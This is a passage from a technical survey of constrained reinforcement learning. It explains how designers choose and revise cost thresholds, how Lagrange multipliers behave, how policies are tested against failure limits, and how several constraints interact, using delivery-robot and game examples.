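The best-supported thresholds come from physics, law or contract, such as the hardware limits of Kim and colleagues' legged robots or the guarantees in a network user's contract. The designer does not have to defend these numbers, but may still have to convert a rate into a discounted sum. An outside standard can also set only the total of several thresholds. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) gives the example of many users who share a fixed budget, where each user's allowance is a threshold that somebody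 still has to choose.

A designer can sometimes derive the threshold from the outcome they care about. If the robot's owner has a repair budget of 1.20 euros per trip and an incident costs 30 euros, the threshold is 0.04 incidents per trip. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this for a simulated cleaning task in which the reward deliberately differs from the true objective. Because of an identity specific to that task, a cap on the cost guarantees a bound on true performance, so the designer can pick the cap that gives the performance they need. However, the experiments use a fixed penalty weight, and the paper leaves training under a hard cap to future work.

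A designer can also justify a threshold with Ray and colleagues' saturation point, the level below which reducing the cost further brings no benefit. If a robot's motor is already quieter than the surrounding traffic, making it quieter helps nobody, so the traffic noise sets the limit. To use this argument, the designer has to know how harm depends on the cost, and for many costs nobody has measured that.

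When none of these is available, researchers often look at what an unconstrained agent does. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, put speed limits on six simulated robots. They trained each robot without a limit for a million steps, then set its limit at half the speed it had reached. The thresholds ranged from 20.14 for a humanoid to 151.99 for a running robot called HalfCheetah. They depend on how well an algorithm learned in a million steps. Longer training would probably have produced faster robots and looser limits. Half the unconstrained speed is a good test condition because the constraint will almost certainly bind, but it may not be a safe speed.

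Benchmark convention is the weakest source for a threshold. Ray and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps for every robot and task, but they packed hazards much more densely into the harder version of each environment, so meeting the same limit required a larger change in behaviour there. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35 per cent of the unconstrained return in the easier environments and 13 per cent in the harder ones. Seven years later, Belouadah and colleagues still used 25, even for robots running under a speed limit.

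Keeping the limit at 25 is useful in a benchmark because it makes results comparable between papers, but Ray and colleagues never recommend that limit for a real system. They trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps, so an agent exactly at the limit throughout would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps before deployment.

### Too loose or out of reach

A threshold above 0.10 has no effect on the delivery robot. This is easy to detect because the multiplier falls to zero, and it is harmless if the designer only wanted a guarantee against worse behavior.

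A loose threshold can help during training. In their larger environment, Roy and colleagues required the game character to reach its goal in only 80 per cent of episodes. They explain that a loose threshold moves the agent away from its starting behaviour, after which the other constraints guide its learning.

An unattainable threshold does more damage. As Szepesvári points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, raising the multiplier on a violated constraint can make a policy's Lagrangian arbitrarily bad, so if every policy violates the constraint, the multiplier keeps rising forever. Suppose the delivery robot's threshold is 0.01, which no mixture of routes can meet, and the step size is 400. From the third round, the robot always takes the slow route, and its multiplier rises by $400 \times (0.02 - 0.01) = 4$ per round. After 1,000 rounds, the multiplier is above 4,000. If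 the designer then corrects the threshold to 0.04, the multiplier falls by 8 per round, and the robot stays on the slow route for about another 500 rounds.

Neural networks can fail outright in this situation. Roy and colleagues gave a game character the impossible requirement of never touching the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million of 10 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the weight kept growing, the network's predictions of future reward and cost diverged, and performance collapsed. Their remedy was to make all the weights, including the weight $\lambda_0$ on the reward, positive numbers that add up to 1:

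$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k.$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, while $a_0$ belongs to the reward. An unmet constraint can then take nearly all the weight, but the policy updates stay bounded, and training remained stable in the same test. Bounded updates protect the network but do not make the threshold easier to meet, and the agent has little incentive to do its task while the constraint is unmet.

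Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, reverse the usual problem by minimising a cost while requiring a minimum reward. This suits a designer who knows how well a task must be done but not what cost is reasonable. For the delivery robot, requiring an average reward of 7 and minimising incidents gives the same policy as allowing 0.04 incidents and maximising reward. An untrained agent can't meet the minimum reward, even if a trained one can, so the multiplier grows early in training and can make learning unstable. Bohez and colleagues keep the combined weights bounded.

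In a small, known environment with one constraint, minimising the cost alone shows whether any policy can meet the threshold. This test is less conclusive for a neural network, because an agent trained only to minimise incidents may miss the threshold either because no policy can meet it or because training did not find one that does.

### Thresholds of zero and Slater's condition

Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods require more than a feasible policy. They require Slater's condition, which is that some policy $\bar\pi$ meets every constraint with room to spare:

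$$J_{C_k}(\bar\pi) \le d_k - c \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and some } c > 0.$$

The room matters because it limits how large the multiplier has to be. At the correct multipliers $\lambda^*$, no policy has a Lagrangian above the best constrained reward $V^*$. The Lagrangian of $\bar\pi$ is at least $J_R(\bar\pi) + \lambda_k^* c$ for each constraint, so

$$\lambda_k^* \le \frac{V^* - J_R(\bar\pi)}{c}.$$

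At a threshold of 0.04, the slow route leaves the delivery robot a margin of 0.02 and earns 1 less than the best policy. The bound is therefore $1/0.02 = 50$, which equals the multiplier.

If costs can't be negative, no policy can have a cost below a threshold of zero. Likewise, no policy for the delivery robot can get below a threshold of 0.02, because that is its lowest possible incident rate. Every multiplier from 50 upwards is then correct, so the correct multipliers no longer have an upper bound.

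In other problems, no finite multiplier can enforce a threshold of zero. The robot from an earlier example chooses a speed $v$, earns a reward of $v$ and has $v^2/100$ incidents per trip. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, its best speed is $50/\lambda$. The multiplier must be 25 for a threshold of 0.04, 250 for 0.0004 and 2,500 for 0.000004. A threshold of zero requires the robot to stand still, but with any finite multiplier it does better by moving slowly. Massiani and colleagues' theorem, under which a finite penalty enforces a strict prohibition, does not apply here because the robot can always reduce incidents by slowing down but cannot eliminate them without stopping.

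This explains part of the instability that researchers have reported at a threshold of zero. The guarantee for agents that keep updating the multiplier after deployment requires a strictly feasible policy, so it does not apply at zero. Guarantees also weaken as $c$ shrinks. In Ding and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the multiplier grows, and the bound on the average violation during training contains a term proportional to it.

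A small positive threshold restores Slater's condition if some policy has a cost below it, but it also changes the requirement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies limits above zero on an expected sum as soft constraints, because they permit states with very high costs as long as the agent is unlikely to reach them. A designer who raises the threshold from 0 to 0.001 for numerical reasons therefore permits one incident per thousand trips.

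### The multiplier as a price

A designer can read the multiplier as a price. If the delivery robot's rewards are in euros, its multiplier of 50 means that each additional incident the owner permits raises the reward by 50 euros. A designer may find it easier to judge whether avoiding an incident is worth 50 euros than whether 0.04 is the right threshold.

Ding and colleagues prove that the best reward is a concave function of the thresholds, so each further loosening adds at most as much reward as the previous one of the same size. In the version of the example where the middle route earns 8, an additional permitted incident is worth about 67 euros while the threshold is below 0.05 and 40 euros above it. At exactly 0.05, the owner would gain 40 euros for each extra incident they permitted and lose about 67 for each one they stopped permitting. The multiplier can settle anywhere between these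 two values, so a single reading may misstate the effect of loosening or tightening the threshold.

The multiplier reported during training can also be misleading. It may still be rising or oscillating, and if a neural network has learned poorly, the multiplier gives the shadow price for the policies the network can find rather than the best ones. With Roy and colleagues' normalised weights, the shadow price is $\lambda_k/\lambda_0$, so a weight of 0.98 on the constraint and 0.02 on the reward gives a shadow price of 49. Any bonus in the training objective also changes the shadow price. With the entropy bonus from an earlier example, the delivery robot's multiplier settled at about 66 instead of 50 because it measured the combined gain in reward and entropy.

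### Whether revising a threshold is weighing by another name

A designer who changes the threshold because the price seems too low or too high is weighing incidents against reward, and the threshold is only a means of setting that trade-off. The robot with adjustable speed has a price of 25 at a threshold of 0.04. If its owner thinks avoiding an incident is worth 100, they should tighten the threshold to 0.0025, where the price is 100 and the speed is 0.5. A fixed penalty of 100 per incident would have given the same speed in one run.

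This objection is correct but incomplete. When the price is the only reason for a revision, a designer using the constrained form still has to make the judgement that a penalty requires. They can make it with better information, though, because they see an incident rate and a price together, whereas someone choosing a penalty has to commit to a price before knowing what rate it will produce.

When rewards rise, a fixed penalty can become too small to keep the agent's expected cost down. A threshold keeps the same limit until someone decides to loosen it, and the Lagrange multiplier rises to enforce that limit.

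Revising a threshold is most dangerous when its shadow price (the reward gained per unit of loosening) is high, because that is when violating the requirement is most profitable. A company that loosens its limits whenever they reduce reward too much will have the weakest limits where it has the strongest incentive to cause harm. If a threshold comes from a law or from other people's rights, a high shadow price is a reason to improve the system or petition the regulator, but not to change the threshold. Ignoring the shadow price would be a mistake, however, if the threshold was a guess. To distinguish these cases, the designer can record before training where each threshold came from and who may change it.

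### Policies that take the threshold as an input

A designer who is unsure of the threshold could train one agent for each candidate, but this takes a lot of training. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a single policy that receives the threshold along with the state. They suggest that a car could use different thresholds on an empty highway and in a crowded city.

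Their method, CCPO, has two stages. In the first, agents collect data at a few thresholds, and the algorithm learns to predict future reward and cost at others. It does this by splitting each prediction into one part that depends on the state and action and another that depends on the threshold $\epsilon$:

$$Q(s,a \mid \epsilon) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} z(\epsilon).$$

In the second stage, the algorithm uses these predictions to compute good action probabilities for many thresholds, including ones at which no agent has collected data. It then trains the policy to match those probabilities.

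Yao and colleagues trained at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, then tested at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. They compared CCPO with two simpler approaches. One adds the threshold to the state and trains an ordinary Lagrangian agent. The other trains separate agents and combines the outputs of the two whose thresholds are nearest. The table gives the average reward on thresholds absent from training, with the average excess over the threshold in brackets:

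| Task | CCPO | Threshold added to the state | Two agents combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 699 (0.8) | 767 (6.3) | 699 (5.6) |
| Car, circling | 402 (1.5) | 331 (12.7) | 461 (9.1) |
| Drone, circling | 626 (0.5) | 699 (15.0) | 292 (7.2) |
| Drone, running | 456 (0.3) | 355 (10.0) | 464 (60.4) |
| Ant, running | 660 (3.3) | 626 (7.8) | 605 (0.0) |

The thresholds in this test average 40, so CCPO's excess is about 8 per cent in the worst task and around 1 per cent in the drone tasks. Giving an ordinary agent its threshold doesn't work nearly as well. When Yao and colleagues removed the first stage of CCPO, its excess in the drone-circling task, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.3 to 8.7, and its reward fell by a third.

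The comparison leaves out a simple alternative, which is to toss a coin before each episode and follow either the policy trained for a threshold of 20 or the one trained for 40. If each policy's expected cost equals its threshold, the agent's expected cost is 30. Combining the outputs of two neural networks at every step doesn't guarantee an expected cost in between, which may be why it failed so badly with the running drone. However, the coin toss can't meet a threshold below 20, and it has the usual drawbacks of randomising. Averaging over thresholds also hides how CCPO did at 10 and 15, which are stricter than any threshold used in training and matter most to a cautious designer.

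*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2023) and *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo et al., 2025) also report policies that adapt to different thresholds. Both use offline learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without acting.

When an agent takes the threshold as an input, the designer can choose the threshold after training, by comparing the agent's behavior and reward at several values. This also makes the limit easier to change after deployment. Anyone who can edit the input can loosen the limit without retraining the agent, so other people have less time to notice the change.

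### Relaxing thresholds at a stated cost

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, start from the problem that designers can often find out how a requirement affects performance only by solving the learning problem. They let training adjust the requirements, and Ding and colleagues bring the idea to reinforcement learning. The designer states a provisional threshold $d$ and a function $h(u)$ that says how bad it is to exceed it by $u$. Training then solves

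$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\; J_R(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d + u.$$

At the solution, the marginal cost of relaxing the threshold equals the multiplier. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies the same rule to forecasting models, where it is hard to know beforehand which error targets a model can reach.

Suppose the delivery robot has the unattainable threshold of 0.01 and $h(u) = \alpha u^2$. Setting the marginal cost, $2\alpha u$, equal to the multiplier, 50, gives $u = 25/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the threshold becomes 0.035 and the robot earns 6.75 per trip. With $\alpha = 500$, the threshold becomes 0.06 and the robot earns 8. From $\alpha = 2{,}500$ upwards, the threshold stays at 0.02, the lowest attainable rate. The multiplier no longer grows without bound, because the threshold rises until some policy can meet it.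 For the same reason, Ding and colleagues' theorems need only a weaker form of Slater's condition, in which some policy stays strictly below the relaxed threshold.

The designer now has to choose $\alpha$, which sets the weight of incidents relative to reward. If they switched the rewards from euros to cents and kept $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the robot would take the fast route on every trip. An ordinary threshold would not be affected. If $h$ were proportional to $u$, the method would be a fixed penalty on incidents above the provisional threshold. The quadratic form is gentler, since it penalizes small excesses lightly and large ones heavily, but it loses part of the appeal of thresholds because the designer must still weigh incidents against reward.

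Ding and colleagues tested their two algorithms on small problems with known dynamics. On a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, a higher $\alpha$ led to less relaxation, as it should, although one algorithm did not converge at the lowest $\alpha$. They also tested a monitoring task like the one described earlier, with minimum times for two of the areas deliberately set too high to meet. The robot never monitored the third area without relaxation, but with relaxation it divided its time among all three and earned more reward.

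The higher reward is unsurprising because the relaxed problem has looser requirements. More usefully, the robot did something sensible instead of abandoning its main task for requirements it could not meet. Whether that is better depends on the requirement. A monitoring schedule can slip a little, but if no policy can meet a limit on injuries, the project should probably stop.

Roy and colleagues mention a less explicit version by Calian and colleagues, which adjusts the multiplier's learning rate so that a constraint becomes soft if the agent can't satisfy it after some time. With this method, the designer doesn't state how much a violation matters and may not notice that a constraint is no longer a hard limit.

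### Estimating an unknown threshold

Sometimes a correct threshold exists but the designer doesn't know it. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of a car entering a country with different traffic laws and a clinical trial that has to find a safe dose. In the paper's model, the agent receives a noisy reading of the threshold each time it acts, and averages recent readings for the same state, action and step of the episode. The averaging window grows during training, so the estimate can follow gradual changes and still become more accurate.

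The agent then adds a margin for error. If it has $N$ readings, episodes last $H$ steps and there are $m$ constraints, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, the margin is

$$\zeta = \min\left\{H,\ \sqrt{\frac{4H^2 \ln(mSAHT/\delta)}{N}}\right\},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability that any estimate is off by more than its margin. A pessimistic agent makes the threshold stricter by $\zeta$, and an optimistic one makes it looser by the same amount. Zuo and He prove that over $T$ episodes, both the total lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The averages per episode therefore shrink, and 100 times as many episodes reduce the bound on them about tenfold. Stricter estimates lead to fewer violations but more lost reward.

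The margins can be very wide. With one constraint, 20 states, 5 actions, 10-step episodes, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, each combination of state, action and step gets 100 readings on average. The margin is about 8.7, while the threshold can only lie between 0 and 10. Reducing the margin to 1 would take more than 7,600 readings of each combination. The pessimistic version also needs a policy that strictly meets the tightened thresholds, and such a policy may not exist when the margins are this wide.

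The model also assumes that the agent can learn the threshold from its environment. A car can do this from a speed-limit sign because a traffic authority has already decided how much risk is acceptable, and if the car misreads the sign, it can correct itself later. A delivery robot on a pavement cannot observe how many incidents people nearby will tolerate. Estimation works only if somebody has already set a threshold. Asking people is another possibility, but it raises the separate problems of learning costs from human data.

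### Checking whether a policy meets its threshold

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether the agent meets it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per cent unsafe steps and the agent's true rate is also 0.1 per cent. A batch of 4,000 independent steps will contain 4 unsafe ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so the measured rate will often be 0.05 or 0.15 per cent, and the multiplier will change in response.

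Steps in a real episode are rarely independent. If the robot stays in a forbidden area for 10 steps each time it enters, the same batch contains 0.4 visits on average. About two thirds of batches then contain no violations, and the standard deviation is about 6 unsafe steps instead of 2.

Larger batches reduce the noise, but they either take longer to collect or include steps from older versions of the policy. Roy and colleagues found that the multipliers overshot when updated very often from a large stock of old steps. In their small environment, they collected a fresh batch before each update. In the large one, they updated at every step, so one step in lava affected 5,000 updates, but they used a learning rate 600 times smaller.

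Testing a finished policy is simpler because the policy no longer changes. If its true failure rate is $p$, it completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 1 per cent, the designer needs enough trials to make this probability at most 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.01. That takes 299 trials without a failure, and the same claim for 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If one trial fails, the designer needs 473 trials in total to support the 1 per cent claim, and if two fail, the total rises to 628.

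The calculation is valid only for one policy chosen before the test. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of its agent, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and gives each 299 trials. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version will have no failures. The team would have to test that version again on new trials before relying on the result. Trials must also resemble deployment, including its mix of starting states, and each trial must match the unit in the constraint. If the constraint limits the probability of a violation per episode, the test needs 299 episodes, not 299 steps from one episode.

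Limits on an average cost raise a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues report a cost of 152.36 for their method on HalfCheetah, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 1.55, against a threshold of 151.99. The policy's true average cost could therefore be slightly under or slightly over the limit. A successful run should look like this when the constraint binds, because the best policy's average cost is exactly at the limit and about half of all estimates will be above it.

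### Safety margins

Designers usually train with a stricter threshold than the real one. The margin between the two has to cover errors in measuring cost, oscillations in the multiplier and any changes between training and deployment. It reduces the expected reward by roughly the multiplier times the margin. If the delivery robot must stay under 0.04 incidents per trip and its designer trains it at 0.03, the robot's reward per trip falls from 7 to 6.5.

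A test is much more likely to succeed if the policy's true failure rate is further below the limit. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent is well under a limit of 1 per cent, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. For the delivery robot, the designer may want a 90 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the incident rate is below 0.04. This takes about 2,900 test trips if the true rate is 0.03 and about 630 if it is 0.02, but the lower rate reduces the reward by another 0.5 per trip.

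Margins only cover errors of the size the designer expected, so they do not help much if a sensor misses most incidents on one route. They can also make a feasible problem infeasible, since each one reduces the slack that Slater's condition requires. If the legal limit were 0.025 incidents per trip, the slow route would meet it, but a designer who subtracted a margin of 0.01 would set the threshold at 0.015, which no policy can meet.

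## Imposing several constraints at once

Suppose the delivery robot's customers also complain about late parcels. The designer adds an indicator cost for lateness, which depends on the route as well:

| Route | Reward per trip | Probability of an incident | Probability of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The slow route meets a limit of 0.04 incidents per trip, and the fast route meets a limit of 20 per cent on late deliveries. No mixture of routes meets both limits, although each limit looks reasonable.

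### When separate limits conflict

If each incident counts as ten late deliveries, the fast route has a combined cost of $10 \times 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.05$, and the other two routes have a combined cost of 0.70 each. Every mixture of the routes therefore has a combined cost of at least 0.70. A policy within both limits would have a combined cost of at most $10 \times 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.60$, so no mixture meets both limits. Weights like these exist whenever the limits of a small CMDP conflict, and a designer who knows the transition probabilities can find them by linear programming.

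Checking each limit separately would miss the conflict, since the lowest possible rates are 0.02 for incidents and 0.05 for lateness. In work on learning from recorded data, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each cost and treats a situation as safe if it is safe for every cost. This works for independent costs. When costs conflict, some of those situations would let the agent meet any one budget, but no single policy would meet all the budgets at once.

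Limits can interact even when a policy can satisfy all of them. *MDPO* (2026) describes a robot hand with one limit on its total cost and another on the cost of each step. Loosening the limit on total cost may improve performance but can also make violations at individual steps more likely.

Many agents can meet every limit by doing very little. Suppose the robot may leave an order in the depot, which earns nothing, causes no incident and never counts as a late delivery. The robot can now meet both limits at once. The best policy takes the middle route for 76 per cent of orders and the slow route for 10 per cent, and leaves the other 14 per cent in the depot. If the designer made both limits ten times stricter, the robot would leave 91 per cent of orders there.

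Even a single limit can have this effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a test with a cost limit of 20 on every task in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 23.5 when the robot had to reach a goal. It met the limit when the robot had to push a box or press buttons, but earned only 1.8 and 2.6 on those tasks. The low returns could mean either that the limit ruled out better policies or that training failed to find them.

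### Five constraints in a video game

Better policies did exist in the video game experiments of Roy and colleagues. Their smaller environment, Arena, had five requirements. Three were the earlier limits on looking away from the marker, standing in lava and running low on energy. The other two allowed the character to spend at most 40 per cent of steps off the ground and at most 1 per cent above a speed limit. The researchers first trained agents on each requirement alone for 3 million steps, with five random seeds. These agents all learned to reach the goal within their limit, though avoiding lava made the task much harder than limiting time off the ground did.

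With all five requirements, the agent met every limit but never learned to reach the goal. While it was violating constraints, training put nearly all the weight on them and little on the reward. Once it found a behaviour that met every constraint, it could hardly change that behaviour without violating one. For example, an agent that has learned to stand still may walk into lava when it first tries to reach the goal.

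Roy and colleagues first fixed this with the success constraint, which requires the character to reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. This constraint has its own multiplier, which grows while the agent falls short of that target. Eventually the multiplier is large enough that the agent breaks some of the other limits to reach the goal, and it learns to meet them again later.

A success constraint gives the agent a signal only when it reaches the goal, which an untrained agent rarely does. The main reward is more helpful because it includes a small bonus for getting closer, but its weight $\lambda_0$ is still tiny. Roy and colleagues therefore let the main reward borrow the success constraint's multiplier $\lambda_S$ whenever that is larger. If $J_S$ measures success, the policy maximises

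$$\max(\lambda_0, \lambda_S)\,J_R(\pi) + \lambda_S\,J_S(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{5}\lambda_k\,J_{C_k}(\pi).$$

With a bootstrap constraint, the main reward takes the success constraint's weight, $\lambda_S$, whenever that is larger than its own. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 0.02, the success constraint 0.30 and the five requirements 0.68 in total. The bonus for getting closer, which is part of the main reward, then counts fifteen times as much as it would under the main reward's own weight. When the agent succeeds often enough, $\lambda_S$ falls and the main reward goes back to its own weight. The bootstrap constraint made learning much faster than the success constraint alone, and the full method also worked with a second learning algorithm.

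In OpenWorld, a much larger environment with buildings, tunnels and jump pads, an agent with four requirements and a bootstrap constraint learned the task and met its limits in up to 50 million steps. Roy and colleagues tested only the full method there, so the experiment shows that the method scales but not which of its parts were necessary. In Arena they compared one requirement with five, so the results don't show how many an ordinary Lagrangian agent can handle.

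### Keeping the multipliers in proportion

All these agents used normalised multipliers, which keep training stable even when a requirement is impossible to meet. But the weights add up to 1, so one constraint can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose the reward and five constraints start with equal weights of one sixth. If one constraint stays unmet until its underlying number $z_k$ is 5 higher than the rest, its weight is

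$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 5} \approx 0.97,$$

and the reward and the other four constraints have less than 0.01 each. An impossible requirement can therefore crowd out the feasible ones as well as the task. If the agent starts violating those, their numbers rise too and they regain some weight. Roy and colleagues' test with an impossible requirement tracked only that requirement and its feasible replacement, so it does not show how well others would hold up.

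Girgis and colleagues found another way for constraints to interfere with each other when they adapted the method to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to fine-tune language models. GRPO samples several attempts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The interference occurs if the reward and costs are combined into one score before this normalization, which is the obvious way to add constraints. Raising the multiplier on lava then makes scores vary more in groups where some attempts hit lava, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the influence of the reward and the other constraints in those groups.

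Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers. They tested this on a grid with 1 per cent limits on stepping in lava and running low on battery, and learning was more stable over 512,000 episodes. They also report better adherence to constraints in driving and mathematical reasoning.

They acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. When 1 of 16 attempts hits lava, the standard deviation of the cost is 0.24, and when 8 do, it is 0.5. Dividing the cost by its standard deviation therefore gives each hit about twice as much weight in the first group. The designer may welcome this extra weight on rare violations but did not ask for it.

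Other methods adjust the direction of each update. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) lists several that coordinate the gradients of conflicting objectives, for example by removing the part of one gradient that opposes another. These methods may help an agent find a policy that meets every limit, but only if such a policy exists.

### One pooled cost or several

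A designer can avoid many multipliers by pooling the costs, as Ray and colleagues did in their Safety Gym experiments. Pooling makes the problem easier, because any policy that meets limits of 20 and 5 on two costs also meets a limit of 25 on their sum. But, like severity weights, it lets the agent trade one hazard for another.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer would accept 20 steps a day in the cycle lane and 5 in flower beds, but sets one combined limit of 25. If cutting through flower beds saves more time per step, the robot may take all 25 steps there, five times what the designer would accept.

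Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared pooled and separate budgets on a Safety Gymnasium task where a car-like robot must avoid dangerous areas and fragile vases. One agent had a single budget for the total cost. The other had separate budgets for entering dangerous areas, touching vases and moving them. Their method limits the expected amount by which an episode exceeds its budget, which is stricter than limiting the expected cost. These are some of the results for separate budgets:

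| Budget for areas | Budget for touching | Budget for moving | Return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 4.30 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 2.36 | 7.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 6.58 | 7.53 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 13.30 | 19.25 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 14.15 | 12.45 |

With every budget at zero, the robot failed at the task and still incurred costs. Loosening only the budget for dangerous areas raised the return by 2.7, and loosening only the budget for moving vases raised it by 6.9. Loosening both raised it by 13.6, more than the sum of the two separate gains, although the uncertainty is large. A designer who loosens one limit at a time may therefore underestimate how much the limits together reduce the return.

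The agent with a pooled budget earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2, so the agent with three budgets of 15 did better on both. This is only modest evidence for separate budgets, because the three add up to 45 while the pooled budget was 25, and the comparison uses one selected setting. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also proposes extending its method with a separate multiplier and budget for each constraint, to avoid merging the costs.

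### Ranked requirements

A CMDP gives its constraints equal priority, so it does not specify which to relax when they conflict. A designer can specify this by ranking them. Suppose the delivery robot can no longer leave orders in the depot, and its designer ranks the incident limit above the lateness limit. The robot first keeps incidents to 0.04 per trip, then makes lateness as rare as it can. It takes the middle route on two thirds of trips and the slow route on the rest, and is late 30 per cent of the time. With the opposite ranking, it always takes the middle route, and is late 20 per cent of the time with 0.05 incidents per trip.

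Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study ranked objectives of this kind. They note that earlier algorithms were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they claim only has the potential to solve these problems.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) ranks objectives without giving them thresholds. The agent minimizes the cost and uses the reward only to choose among policies that achieve this minimum. In one version, the agent predicts the future cost of each available action, keeps the actions whose predicted cost is within a small tolerance of the lowest, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues recommend ranking for designers who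 want an agent to be as safe as possible but do not know what level of safety is attainable.

But an agent that ranks safety first may do nothing if that is the safest option. A delivery robot that put avoiding incidents first and could leave orders in the depot would leave them all there. When Skalse and colleagues tested algorithms on a grid with unsafe squares and some random movement, one of their own was the safest but earned no reward. Two others earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the three constrained methods. In a test at a busy road junction, no algorithm caused noticeably fewer collisions than random driving, but the agents with ranked objectives still improved their reward.

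The tolerance reintroduces a threshold. If the delivery robot may exceed its lowest possible incident rate of 0.02 by up to 0.02, its limit is effectively 0.04. Skalse and colleagues also show that losses can add up when the tolerance applies to each decision. With a tolerance of $\tau$, the discounted total for the top-ranked objective can be as much as $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best possible. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.

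### Requirements that soften when unmet

The method in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) relaxes a constraint if the agent cannot meet it. During training, it adjusts the multiplier's step size to reduce the error in the agent's predictions of future reward and penalties. In one test with an attainable limit, the step size grew while violations were frequent, then shrank once the agent met the limit. When the limit was unattainable, the step size fell almost to zero, so the multiplier stopped growing and the agent then trained as if with a fixed penalty.

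They tested the method on four simulated control tasks, with some limits that agents could meet and some that they could not. The overshoot in the table is the average amount by which violations exceeded the limit:

| Method | Return | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 |
| Softened constraint | 921 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 648 | 0.17 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 |
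| Fixed penalty of 1 | 684 | 0.17 |

The softened constraint halved the overshoot with almost no loss of return. Calian and colleagues ranked the methods by subtracting 1,000 times the overshoot from the return, which put the softened constraint first and the fixed penalty of 0.1 in second place. If they had subtracted 5,000 times the overshoot, the ordinary Lagrangian method would have beaten the softened one. So even here, the choice of method depends on how much violations matter compared with the task.

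Each of these experiments had only one constraint. If several softened constraints conflicted, the values at which their multipliers stopped growing would determine which constraint the policy violated. Ranking the constraints at least makes that choice explicit.

### Whether a success threshold brings the weighing back

The success constraint in Arena makes the task one more requirement, and Roy and colleagues say that a strict success threshold gives it priority. One might object that a designer who picks 99 per cent rather than 80 is weighing the task against the other requirements, and that constraints were supposed to make such weighing unnecessary.

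The objection has little force in Arena. The final agent reached its goal and met all five limits, so meeting the success threshold did not require violating any of them. The threshold helped training find a policy that was already feasible.

The delivery robot's limits conflict with its task. If it can leave orders in the depot, its limits of 0.04 incidents per trip and 20 per cent lateness allow it to deliver at most 86 per cent of orders. A success threshold of 80 per cent is therefore feasible, but one of 99 per cent is not. For the robot to deliver every order, the designer would have to allow 0.05 incidents per trip or 30 per cent lateness, or loosen both limits by less. Like revising a single threshold, changing these limits requires a judgement about how much deliveries, incidents and delays matter.

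Similar choices arise with language models. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) trains them to maximise one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A model gains nothing from exceeding a threshold, so if harmlessness has a threshold and helpfulness is the objective, only helpfulness is rewarded once the model is harmless enough. The designer therefore has to decide which quality should keep improving, as well as how much of the other is enough.

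## Learning costs from human data

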